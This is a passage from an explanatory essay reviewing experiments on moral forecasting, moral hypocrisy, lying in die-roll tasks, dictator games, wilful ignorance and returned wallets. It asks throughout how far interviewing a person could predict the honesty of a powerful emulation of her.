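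Several things could explain why people were more willing to act when the choice was real in Ghent, but less willing in Leicester. Bostyn and Roets point out that the orphans lost part of a gift, weeks later and on another continent, whereas the mice were in the room and facing pain. Colman and colleagues also warn against generalizing from pain to other kinds of harm. Whatever the reason, interviewers can't correct imagined answers by always shifting them in the same direction.

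When the meals were imagined, some respondents' moral judgments also differed from their predictions of their own behavior. Of the British respondents, 31 percent said it would be morally wrong to divert the ball, but only 9 percent said they would refrain, so at least a fifth expected to do something they had called wrong. An interviewer who asks only what someone would do, or only what they think is right, shouldn't assume the answer to the other question.

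Later experiments used human recipients. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and a larger team put 794 participants in a room with three people wired for painful but safe electric shocks. Two of the three would be shocked unless the participant redirected the shock to the third. The paper reports that this time, answers to imaginary dilemmas did "moderately predict" behavior. In a popular essay, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest." The study had four times as many participants as the mouse study, so the most plausible reading is that a weak link exists.

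The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not predict the second, which is possible even though most people repeated their choice. If four in five people choose the same option each time, about a third will switch even when their two choices are unrelated. Someone who switched wasn't necessarily inconsistent, because they may have been following a principle of taking turns, which a question about a single shock could not have revealed.

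*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the lives at stake in trolley problems with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. All 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss were more likely to do so again with real bonuses, and those who had once let a larger loss happen were more likely to do that again. There was weaker evidence that people who had chosen to actively cause needless harm would do so again. It is impressive that any link lasted so long, although the stakes were tiny. "Dark" personality traits such as psychopathy and narcissism had predicted harmful choices in the imaginary problems but not with the bonuses.

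### Forecasting one's own conduct

Trolley problems are unfamiliar, and people may predict their own behavior better in situations they know. Epley and Dunning studied everyday generosity in *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000), and Dunning gives the figures in *The paradox of knowing* (2013). Before a charity drive, 83 percent of students said they would buy a daffodil. The students predicted that 56 percent of their peers would, and 43 percent did. In a game where each of two players could cooperate or betray the other, 84 percent expected to cooperate. Players predicted that 64 percent of others would, and 61 percent did.

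Dunning's explanation is that people know how circumstances constrain others but think of their own conduct as a product of their intentions. In a later study with Emily Balcetis, students predicted whether they would help someone who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at about 90 percent, whether they were alone or in a group. For other students, they predicted a drop from 72 percent alone to 50 percent in a group. In fact, 50 percent of students helped when alone and 23 percent helped when in a group. The students predicted quite accurately how much being in a group would reduce helping by others, but they assumed it would not affect them, and they greatly overestimated how many others would help in either situation.

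People's predictions of their own behavior can be too optimistic and still distinguish fairly well between those who will act and those who won't. In one voting study, people's predictions correlated at 0.51 with whether they voted. But predictions by strangers who knew only five facts about each person's view of the election did almost as well, at 0.48. If that held for moral conduct, spending months asking someone you might emulate to predict her own behavior might add little to a stranger's informed guess.

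People can also behave better than they expect to. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave some participants a chance to cheat on a math task and asked others to forecast how much they would cheat. Participants who had the chance cheated less than the forecasters expected to. They also showed more physical arousal, and two measures of it, sweating and breathing-related changes in heart rhythm, together statistically accounted for the difference in cheating. In a follow-up, *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, forecasters again predicted more cheating than took place.

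The hot-cold gap fits this result well, because the forecasters would not have felt the nervousness that held the others back. Without that fear, people could overestimate both how daring they would be on a stage and how readily they would cheat. By the same reasoning, though, seeing a stranger in pain should have made FeldmanHall's volunteers more generous than the people who only imagined it, and they were much less generous. Colman and colleagues explain that case by adding that people sometimes overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be. A theory that allows both errors can explain almost any result afterwards, so it gives interviewers little help in deciding beforehand which way to adjust an answer.

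### Asking better scenario questions

FeldmanHall's second study suggests making the question as much like the real task as possible. Interviewers could hand Ruth a form and a pile of tickets and have her fill in 20 claims, instead of asking whether she would be honest about expenses. Employers do a weaker version of this when they ask job applicants how they would handle a specific problem at work.

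Realistic detail doesn't always help, though. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the trolley problem to a television game show, where contestants stood to lose prize money. People found this more believable than the runaway train. With the train, more of them said that a passenger should intervene than that a bystander should. With the imagined game show, more said that an audience member should intervene than that a contestant should. But when the researchers ran the game for real, judgments about what the person should do followed the same pattern as with the train, so the more believable story had predicted them less well. Making people go through the decisions seems to be what helped in Cambridge, and it is also the attraction of testing an emulation in staged situations instead of questioning the original.

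Interviewers can also ask what other people would do, as Dunning recommends. Ruth might say she would report the 3-dollar bus fare, then guess that half her colleagues would claim for a taxi. Her guess about her colleagues is probably a better starting point for predicting Ruth than her answer about herself. Such guesses aren't always reliable, since 74 percent of the people FeldmanHall and colleagues surveyed wrongly thought real stakes would make participants kinder. Ruth's guess also describes an average colleague, so it can't show that she is more honest than the rest. To justify a more favorable forecast, interviewers would need evidence about Ruth herself, such as her old expense claims.

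Both methods work best for situations that many people have already faced. Ruth has seen how her colleagues fill in expense forms, and interviewers can reproduce the details. No human mind has yet run as software with great power, so a candidate asked how others behave in that position would have to imagine that behavior too.

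## Moral hypocrisy: appearing fair while taking the better share

People who wrongly predict their own conduct may have imagined the situation poorly, but Daniel Batson suspected that moral hypocrisy often plays a part too. A hypocrite, as he uses the term, will gladly choose a fair procedure as long as she can make it come out in her favor. In the 1990s he and his colleagues began testing this idea with two laboratory tasks and a coin.

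### Two tasks and a coin

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female undergraduates. Each student thought the study was about how rewards affect performance. She had to assign one task to herself and the other to a second participant, who didn't exist. One task could earn a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other was boring and earned nothing. She chose alone behind a closed door, knowing that the other person would never meet her or learn that anyone had chosen. The philosopher Maureen Sie describes this procedure and its later versions in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (2015).

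In the first study the experimenters didn't mention morality, and 16 of 20 students took the better task. These students more or less admitted to ordinary selfishness when they later rated the morality of their choice, giving it an average of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. The few who had given the better task away averaged 8.4.

In the next version, students read that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance. They also got a coin in a sealed plastic wrapper, which they could flip if they wanted. Ten of the 20 students flipped it, and nine of those ten got the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin toss, at least nine would have gotten it only about once in 93 tries. Students who didn't flip took the better task just as often, so the coin didn't improve the other participant's chances. But the flippers who got the better task rated their decision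 at 7.1, compared with 3.6 for those who hadn't flipped.

### How many people obeyed the coin

In later versions with a plain or labeled coin, 85 to 90 percent of flippers gave themselves the better task. To estimate how many were honest, suppose that a share h of the flippers obey the coin and the rest take the better task however it lands. Half of the honest flippers win, so the share of all flippers who end up with the better task is

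x = h/2 + (1 − h) = 1 − h/2,

which gives

h = 2(1 − x).

If x is 0.90, h is 0.20, and if x is 0.85, h is 0.30. By this estimate, only 20 to 30 percent of flippers let the coin decide. The coin favored half of the rest anyway, so about 35 to 40 percent of all flippers would have cheated by taking the better task after losing.

The estimate assumes that the coin is fair and that nobody who wins the flip gives the better task away. If a few winners do, the formula overstates h. A much bigger assumption is that people are either always honest or always selfish. Suppose instead that every flipper has the same probability q of accepting a losing flip. Then x = 1/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1 − q/2, which is the same formula with q in place of h. With one flip per person, researchers can't distinguish a group in which one person in five is always honest, and would be a good candidate for emulation, from a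 group in which everyone is honest one time in five and there might be no good candidates.

Ten flippers is also a very small sample. Nine out of ten is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with true rates from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent, which puts h anywhere between almost zero and 0.89.

### Larger samples

Nobody seems to have published a large preregistered replication with the original materials. The closest study is a master's thesis, *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (Defever, 2016). Defever consulted Batson, used his materials, and filmed 161 students at Michigan State University. The sides of the coin were labeled "self" and "other" to make the result of a flip unambiguous. Of the 81 students who flipped it, 57 (70 percent) took the better task, which gives an h of 0.59.

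We can use the film to check the formula. Defever's published averages imply that about 37 students lost the flip, and 16 of them took the better task anyway. So roughly 57 percent of those who lost accepted the result, close to the 59 percent the formula gives.

Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, moved the experiment online, where American participants divided a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task between themselves and a stranger. In two of the three studies, participants used their own coin. Of those who said they had flipped it, 68 percent of 101 people in one study and 69 percent of 242 in the other, which was preregistered, reported getting the short task, so h was a little above 60 percent in both.

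The bias is therefore real, but Batson's small samples probably made people who flipped the coin look more dishonest than they usually are. In the larger samples, most people who flipped seem to have followed the result. Economists have since measured similar cheating with private die rolls.

But changing the procedure can drastically alter the result. In their remaining study, Dong and colleagues replaced the coin with a computerized draw that always assigned the long task, and 88 percent of the 233 people who used it started the short task anyway. They suggest that participants may have doubted that the draw was random. Clicking on the wrong task may also have been easier than lying about a coin flip. Either way, h describes how people behave under one procedure, and interviewers couldn't treat it as the proportion of honest people in a population.

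### Whether people fool themselves

Batson's explanation is that many of the flippers deceived themselves. *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999), which reports his group's next experiments, considers two ways a person can do this: she can misperceive what she did, or avoid comparing it with her standards.

A student who flips an ordinary coin and sees tails can easily make the mistake of deciding that tails meant she gets the raffle ticket. Batson's group labeled the sides to prevent this, and the results were still unfair, so the bias doesn't depend on confusion about what each side meant.

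To test the second kind of self-deception, Batson's group placed some students in front of a mirror. In earlier research, people who could see themselves were more aware of falling short of their standards and cheated less on a test. With the mirror, exactly half of the students who flipped the coin took the better task, as expected if everyone obeyed the coin. The group concluded that without a mirror, people had avoided comparing their conduct with their standards. When the experimenters used a mirror but didn't emphasize fairness beforehand, some people seemed to adjust their standards instead. Sie reports that four of 14 participants then said the most moral choice was to give oneself the better task, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks.

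The mirror result is weak evidence because, as Defever points out, only ten people flipped the coin in front of the mirror. Even if people who flip in front of a mirror get the better task 70 percent of the time, five or fewer in a group of ten would get it about 15 percent of the time. Defever put some students in front of one large mirror and surrounded others with twelve more. Flippers took the better task 73 percent of the time with the one mirror and 70 percent with the additional mirrors, compared with 68 percent when the mirrors faced away.

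Honest winners had done nothing wrong and might have raised the flippers' average rating, so the cheaters' ratings of themselves are more informative. In *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) secretly observed the flips to separate the cheaters from the honest winners. The cheaters rated their decision at 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people who took the better task without flipping. Carrying out a fair procedure apparently made the cheaters feel better about ignoring its result.

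But they don't seem to have fooled themselves completely. In Defever's thesis, people who lost the flip and took the better task anyway rated their decision at 5.1, far below the 7.7 of people who won honestly and not much above the 4.3 of people who took the better task without flipping. Of the 16 who cheated, 13 still said that the most moral way to assign the tasks was to use a fair method or give the other person the better one.

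People who want a fair result should be just as willing to accept a coin flip they can't adjust. Batson had already tried having the experimenter make the assignment in 1997. Lonnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, later studied the question with a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. Their participants were willing to let a coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result.

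Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that hypocrites consciously manage the impression they make rather than deceive themselves. The result counts against thorough self-deception, because someone who had convinced herself that she wanted fairness would have accepted either coin. But it doesn't quite prove that the motive was conscious. People can avoid a procedure they can't control without admitting why, just as they can put off opening a bill without deciding to ignore it.

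### Good intentions that give way

A more sympathetic explanation is overpowered integrity, in which the student sincerely intends to be fair when she picks up the coin but abandons that intention once she loses the flip and faces the boring task.

In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Thompson say they found evidence both for hypocrisy and for a sincere wish to be moral that gets overpowered. One experiment added electric shocks to the worse task. According to Sie, only about 30 percent of people then used the coin, and everyone took the better task. Many people thus stopped even trying to look fair, as we would expect if the wish to avoid shocks had overpowered a sincere wish to be moral. But hypocrites might do the same, because avoiding pain is a good enough excuse that they no longer need the coin to look respectable.

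Another version of the experiment gives clearer evidence of hypocrisy. When participants knew that the other person would learn how they had assigned the tasks, concern about how they would look led more of them to flip the coin. About 80 percent did, but the division of tasks stayed as lopsided as before. Overpowered integrity also doesn't easily explain why Lonnqvist's participants avoided a coin flip they couldn't fudge, since people who sincerely intended to be fair should have accepted it.

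The two explanations matter differently for choosing a candidate. A hypocrite may already cheat over a raffle ticket, so interviewers could in principle catch her in a small test. Someone whose integrity gives way only when honesty would mean giving up a lot could pass hundreds of small tests honestly, and her emulation could still cheat when it had a great deal to gain.

Sie objects that it isn't clear the participants did anything wrong. If two people kneel to pick up someone's groceries and both see a valuable bracelet at the same moment, it would be awkward for one of them to just grab it. But if one person arrives first and finds it alone, few of us would expect her to toss a coin with the next person who comes along. The student assigning the tasks is like the lucky first arrival, and the experimenters were the ones who suggested that fairness required an equal chance. Sie thinks calling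 a principle moral can lead people to endorse it and judge themselves by it, even if they don't and shouldn't follow it in everyday life.

If so, part of the gap in these experiments is between how people acted and a principle they had only just read on an instruction sheet. That is a good reason not to call the students who ignored the coin hypocrites. It is a weaker defense of those who flipped the coin, lost, and took the better task anyway, because anyone who felt entitled to that task could have taken it without flipping.

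### Judging oneself and judging strangers

People can also protect a moral self-image by applying different standards to themselves and others. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested this in *Moral Hypocrisy: Social Groups and the Flexibility of Virtue* (2007). Participants who gave themselves the easier task judged their own conduct more leniently than other participants judged a stranger who did the same. People were also more forgiving when the selfish person belonged to their own group, even though the groups were arbitrary. In a 2008 experiment, the double standard disappeared when participants had to remember a string of digits while judging. Valdesolo and DeSteno inferred that people react to their own unfairness as they would to a stranger's, but then excuse it if they have mental capacity to spare.

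The group effect has not held up well. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the 2007 study online with arbitrary groups and a nationally representative sample of 610 Americans, then ran a version with 606 people, half Democrats and half Republicans. They failed to replicate the original findings, in which people forgave members of their own group more readily than outsiders. They found two narrower biases. People who identified strongly with their arbitrary group favored its members, and partisans were harsher on the other party. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2007 study.

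Two recent studies bear on whether people judge others more harshly than themselves. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, 61 people chose between more money for themselves and fewer electric shocks for someone else. At least a week later, they saw the same choices again, without being told they were the same, and rated how much blame a person deserved for taking the money. Many blamed others for choices like those they had made themselves. Unlike most of the coin experiments, this study compares each person's judgments with their own conduct. But participants rated only other people's choices, so those who would have blamed themselves just as severely also count as hypocrites.

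Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) also tested the effect of mental load in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*. They had 150 Chinese students judge imagined transgressions, some by themselves and some by others. Students who had memorized an easy string, such as 3333333, were about half a point more lenient toward themselves than toward others. The difference almost vanished among those who had memorized a harder string, such as f594jn8. It was a full point in a third group, which had first done a tiring color-naming task.

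This broadly supports the 2008 result, but the effects are suspiciously large. Memorizing the harder string of digits reduced the double standard by about 1.5 standard deviations, although students said it had interfered only mildly with their reading. In a later experiment, mental load no longer reduced the double standard after participants had looked at war-related pictures. It would therefore be premature to have candidates memorize digits during interviews to get more honest answers. For an emulation, it would matter even more whether having great power widens the double standard.

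### Passing a sincere interview

The economist Robert Frank argued that people detect deception so well that faking principles takes a lot of effort, and that natural selection therefore favored people who really have them. If he is right, a long interview should expose most impostors. But in *Moral masquerades* (2008), Batson argues that moral hypocrisy fully succeeds only with self-deception, which also makes it easier to deceive others. Interviewers can't catch self-deceived candidates in a lie, because those candidates believe what they are saying.

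In Batson's experiments, people's reports of how morally responsible they were did not predict whether they acted fairly. In Dong and colleagues' preregistered study, people who said that being moral was central to who they were chose the fair-looking options more often. But among participants who then flipped their own coin, these people were no less likely than others to report getting the short task.

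That last result may make the questionnaire look worse than it is. With a private coin, researchers can't distinguish cheats from honest winners, which hides part of any real link between the answers and cheating. With the rigged draw, where Dong and colleagues could identify every cheat, people who placed more importance on being moral cheated somewhat less. Dong and colleagues suspect that these people worried about being traced, but better measurement could also explain the result. Other questions may also predict behavior better. In an earlier version of Lonnqvist's paper, people who valued universalism, roughly concern for everyone's welfare, were more likely to act with integrity.

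Selecting a person to emulate might make the problem worse. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Being good to look good*, found that people who described themselves as more moral judged others' transgressions more harshly than their own, particularly if they cared a lot about their reputation. Someone hoping to be the original for a powerful emulation has an unusually strong reason to care about their reputation.

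Suppose the interviewers ask Ruth whether she would let a coin decide which of two accountants gets the better assignment. She says yes and means it. She may even have flipped a coin before, lost, found a reason to take the better assignment anyway, and remembered being fair. If the interviewers kept asking whether she was sincere, they would only confirm that she was.

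## Honesty and fairness when nobody can check

Because sincere answers can mislead, researchers also study how people behave when they could profit from a lie without getting caught. Much of this research uses a task introduced by the economists Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns money based on her report, such as a dollar per point.

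Suppose 600 people do this. If everyone were honest, about 100 would report a six. If 200 report a six, and nobody who rolled a six reported a lower number, then about 100 of them lied and the rest told the truth. The experimenters learn roughly how dishonest the group was, but they can't tell which people lied.

### How much people lie about a die

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. Some studies used coins or draws from an urn, so the paper puts all the reports on one scale. A group scores 0 if it earns what honest people would earn on average, and 1 if everybody claims the highest possible payment. The average score was 0.234, so people passed up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a die that pays a dollar per point, that means they would earn about $4.09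 on average, compared with $3.50 if everybody were honest and $6 if everybody claimed a six.

As with Batson's coin, this average could come from a few people who always lie or from many who lie a little, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of people are honest. In almost all the studies with six outcomes, people reported the second-highest one more often than expected by chance, so at least some liars claimed less than the maximum.

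The most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, but larger rewards barely changed the result. People also didn't become greedier when they reported as many as 50 times in a row. This is encouraging, but 50 dollars is far less than a powerful emulation might gain by lying.

Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, analyzed 565 experiments and concluded that the size of the reward does matter. Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks they included, such as the *sender-receiver game*, in which one player knows which of two options pays the other more and sends a true or false message about it. Some experiments with this game had found more lying when there was more to gain, while several die-roll studies had found no such effect. Gerlach and colleagues also found more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies, so laboratory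 experiments may make people look somewhat less honest than they usually are.

### Being honest and looking honest

People might tell the truth about a die roll because lying bothers them, or because they don't want to look like liars. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to separate these motives.

In one experiment, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the share of winning draws rose from 10 to 60 percent, the estimated share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. The desire to be believed would explain this increase, since a claimed win looks less suspicious when wins are common. Discomfort about lying would not explain it alone, because the lie is the same whatever the odds.

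In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the experimenters could look up the true result. People then exaggerated less, even though a procedure hid their identities. They didn't seem to be copying each other. When the experimenters changed people's estimates of how often others would report the better result, the estimates moved by more than 20 percentage points, but people's own reports hardly changed.

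A wish to look honest can't fully explain the results either. If people cared only about looking honest and making money, they would often all give the same report, which never happened in the 90 studies. Only two of the many models Abeler and colleagues tested fit all the results, and both combine a preference for being honest with a preference for being seen as honest.

Almost any record of a candidate's past honesty will reflect both her desire to be honest and her desire to look honest to others, because other people could usually have found out at least some of what she did. An emulation of her that nobody could observe would still want to be honest, but the desire to look honest to others would restrain it much less. She might also want to look honest to herself, which would still matter when she was alone.

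### The Ten Commandments experiment

The best-known theory about looking honest to oneself is *self-concept maintenance*, which Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008. According to this theory, people cheat for profit, but only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Ruth can claim 45 dollars for a bus ride and think of it as a taxi fare she might have paid, but she would find it harder to explain a claim of 400 dollars to herself.

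The theory implies that people should cheat less when they have just been thinking about their moral standards. Mazar, Amir and Ariely tested this with the *matrix task*, in which participants look for two numbers that add up to exactly 10 in each of a series of grids. Some participants kept their sheet of grids, so they could claim any score. Before the task, participants tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) gives the original results. People who could cheat claimed an average of 4.22 solved grids after recalling books and 2.77 after recalling the commandments. Those who couldn't cheat solved about 3.1 in either case, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

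Twenty-five laboratories then repeated the experiment with 5,786 students, following a plan that the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 students. Among students who could cheat, those who recalled the commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more grids than those who recalled books. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so a reduction near the original 1.45 is very unlikely. The reminder didn't work detectably better in laboratories with more religious students.

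The replication is a less decisive test of the theory as a whole, because there was hardly any cheating for a reminder to prevent. After recalling books, students who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, compared with 1.16 in the original. Students also had little to gain by cheating, because each study paid only two randomly chosen participants $10 per grid. With 200 participants, an extra grid was worth 10 cents on average. Students might have cheated more for a larger reward, and a reminder might then have had some effect. But nobody should assume that having a candidate recite her principles will make her, or a copy of her, more honest.

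### How reliable the research on cheating is

Several well-known papers on dishonesty no longer count as evidence, because journals retracted them over problems with their data. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2012), which had reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign them first. In 2023 *Psychological Science* retracted *Evil Genius?* (2014), about dishonesty and creativity, and *The Moral Virtue of Authenticity* (2015). The 2012 paper therefore gives Ruth's firm no good reason to expect more honest claims if it moves the signature line to the top of its expense form.

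The remaining literature has weaknesses too. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) collected 286 test results from 99 of the articles that Gerlach and colleagues had used, and 69 percent of them were statistically significant. From their distribution, Bartoš estimated that only about 8 percent of all the tests researchers had run, including unpublished ones, were significant. He expected about 38 percent of the studies with significant results to succeed if researchers repeated them exactly, with a plausible range of 26 to 49 percent. Of the 61 articles with more than one result, 11 had results that agreed too well to be believable.

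Bartoš selected the results alone, which could have introduced bias, but his conclusions held up when he replaced a quarter of the results with simulated ones from well-run studies. His sample ends before 2019, so newer research may be better.

These problems mostly affect claims that changing the situation makes people more or less honest. The overall level of lying in die-roll studies is probably more trustworthy, because researchers usually wanted to compare conditions, and editors had less reason to care whether the average report was 3.9 or 4.2. Even so, Gerlach and colleagues found substantial signs of publication bias in almost all their measures of dishonesty.

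### Sharing money in secret

People can also be selfish without lying. In dictator games like the one Lonnqvist and colleagues used, many people give the other player some of the money. They may care about the other person, or they may not want the experimenter to think badly of them.

In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) tried to remove the second motive with a *double-blind* procedure, in which even the experimenters couldn't learn who had given what. Fourteen people in one room each took an envelope. Twelve envelopes each held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held only blank slips. Each person opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, took out any ten of the bills and slips, and left the rest for a stranger in another room. The returned envelopes all felt equally thick, and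 a stranger who found only paper couldn't know whether the envelope had ever held money.

Of the 36 people who had money to divide, two-thirds left none, and 84 percent left at most one dollar. Only two left exactly half. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games mostly reflects what people expect from others, not a private wish for equality. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* summarizes a 1996 follow-up in which people gave more as the experimenters weakened anonymity step by step, although most individual steps made no statistically significant difference.

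Later evidence suggests that anonymity has much less effect than this. Grech, Nax and Soos (2022), in *Incentivization matters*, corrected and reanalyzed data from 445 versions of the dictator game. Other things being equal, double-blind procedures changed giving by less than one percent of the money. *Big experimenter is watching you! Anonymity and prosocial behavior in the laboratory* also reports that hiding people's identities from the experimenter had no significant effect in any of three common games. Koch and Normann (2005) compared an ordinary double-blind game with one in which the recipients didn't even know they were part of an experiment. The dictators gave just as much in the second game, which suggests those who give at all do so for reasons of their own.

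The many later games deserve more weight than the envelope experiment with 36 students. But it is a little odd that people lied less about a draw when they could be observed, yet gave almost the same amount. This may be because an observer who knows the draw can prove that someone lied, while a dictator-game player who keeps the money has broken no rule.

Feeling entitled to the money makes a much bigger difference. In the data that Grech and colleagues reanalyzed, dictators who had earned the money gave away about 17 percentage points less of it. They resemble the version of Ruth who pads her claim because she has worked sixty unpaid hours. Interviewers who worry only about whether an emulation will be watched may overlook what it believes it has earned, which could be a great deal after years of useful work.

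Hoffman's procedure may also have influenced behavior in ways unrelated to anonymity. Students told how to remove money in secret may have guessed that the experimenters expected them to take it. The two envelopes without money also gave takers cover, since a recipient who found only blank paper might have been given one of those.

### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang studied such cover directly. Participants chose between two options, A and B, that paid both themselves and another person. There were two possible sets of payments:

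| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other person | $5 for each |
| Interests agree | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other person | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other person |

When participants knew that their interests conflicted with the other person's, 74 percent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the other person would get four dollars more. Other participants knew only that a coin flip had selected one of the two sets of payoffs. They could click a button to find out which one, at no cost, but 44 percent chose without looking. Among those whose interests did conflict with the other person's, only 37 percent chose B, half the share in the first group.

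Someone who doesn't look has a respectable reason to choose A. As far as she knows, the other person is equally likely to get $1 or $5 whichever option she picks, so taking the extra dollar doesn't lower the other person's average payoff of $3. Declining to click is the selfish step, and it is easy to take without noticing that it is selfish.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, conclude that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. If so, an interview could easily miss the problem. Suppose Ruth's firm charges some trips to a general fund and others to a junior colleague's training budget, and a link on the expense form shows which. Ruth correctly tells the interviewers that she would enter the true fare if she saw that the 42 dollars would come from her colleague's budget. But when she fills in the form,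 she doesn't click the link, so she doesn't find out where the money would come from.

People might also have more innocent reasons for not clicking, such as laziness or impatience. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) tested these explanations by having people open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the other person's payments. Looking and not looking took equal effort, and the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share who chose the fair option when interests conflicted still fell from 78 to 22 percent. The experiment had only 27 dictators, so these percentages are very rough, but they make it less likely that people in the original experiment were just saving themselves a click.

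Larger collections of studies confirm the effect but suggest it is smaller. In Linh Vu and colleagues' *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), which covers 6,531 participants, 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. When people could avoid this information, they made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often than when they received it automatically, less than half the 37-point drop in the original experiment.

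The amount of avoidance also depends heavily on the details of the experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) pooled 14 studies that used the original type of game and found that 45 percent of people stayed ignorant, close to the first result, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 percent. In one experiment, the rate dropped sharply when people had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fell further when the payments were shown unless people chose to hide them. In another, putting the decision to look and the choice of payments on separate screens substantially reduced avoidance. Some studies in Norway, in donation settings and in situations involving trust found no effect of this kind.

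Grossman and Hua also warn that inattention or limited memory may account for a sizable part of the avoidance. But people often do look when the answer is unlikely to oblige them to give anything up, which inattention alone doesn't easily explain. A few people avoid the information because they intend to be generous and don't want to learn what they will give up.

This sensitivity to details could help or hurt in the case of an emulation. Its operators could show it the consequences of its choices without waiting for it to ask. But an emulation that managed thousands of projects couldn't read every report, so it would always have an innocent excuse for not having read a particular one.

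Most of these experiments compare groups, but people choosing a candidate would want to know how much one person uses such excuses. *Wigglers and the Willing*, a preprint, proposes a way to measure this. Each participant divides money in three situations: between herself and another person, between two other people, and when she could plausibly deny responsibility. The researchers look for the point where her choice switches in each situation. If she becomes more selfish only when she can deny responsibility, the difference indicates how much she exploits that. To be useful for choosing a candidate, the measure would also have to give similar results months later and in situations that don't look like economics experiments.

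### Lost wallets

Many experiments have documented small-scale cheating, but the largest field experiment on honesty suggests that people can be honest even when it means giving up something valuable. Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd published it in 2019 as *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, theaters, post offices and other places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, they told an employee at the front desk that they had found the wallet on the street, and left it there. Each wallet was a transparent case containing business cards with the supposed owner's email address, and most also held a grocery list and a key.

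Employees contacted the owner about 40 percent of the time when the wallet contained no money and 51 percent of the time when it contained about $13 in local currency. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tried about $94, the rates were 46 percent with no money, 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger one. Americans who were asked to predict the results expected the rates to fall as the sum rose.

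Cohn and colleagues suggest two reasons why employees were more likely to report a wallet with more money in it. Employees cared somewhat about the owner, since they were more likely to report a wallet that held a key, which was useless to anyone else. They also didn't want to see themselves as thieves, and keeping a wallet feels more like theft when it holds more money. The second reason is close to self-concept maintenance, but here the wish to see oneself as honest encourages people to return the money. A person who can pass off 42 dollars as a taxi fare may have no similar excuse for keeping 94 dollars from somebody else's wallet.

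The employees weren't completely unobserved, however. The stranger who handed them the wallet at work might have come back to ask about it, and colleagues might have been nearby, although the researchers found little sign that cameras or other people in the room explained the results. Contacting the owner is also an imperfect measure of honesty. In a 2023 replication in China, only about a quarter of recipients emailed the owner, but more than three-quarters kept the wallet safe for the owner to collect. This suggests the original study underestimated honesty in some countries.

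The wallet and die-roll studies differ in more than the amount of money. A wallet belongs to a named person, while the money in a die-roll study usually comes from the experimenters. But the victim alone can't explain the difference in behavior, since Abeler and colleagues cite almost a dozen studies in which the money came from another participant and people lied about as much. It may matter more whether the act can be described in a flattering way. A false report of a six looks just like good luck, but nobody would mistake keeping a stranger's wallet for that. If this is right, the decisions to worry about in an emulation might be the ambiguous ones, even where an openly dishonest one would bring a larger gain.

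### Who cheats

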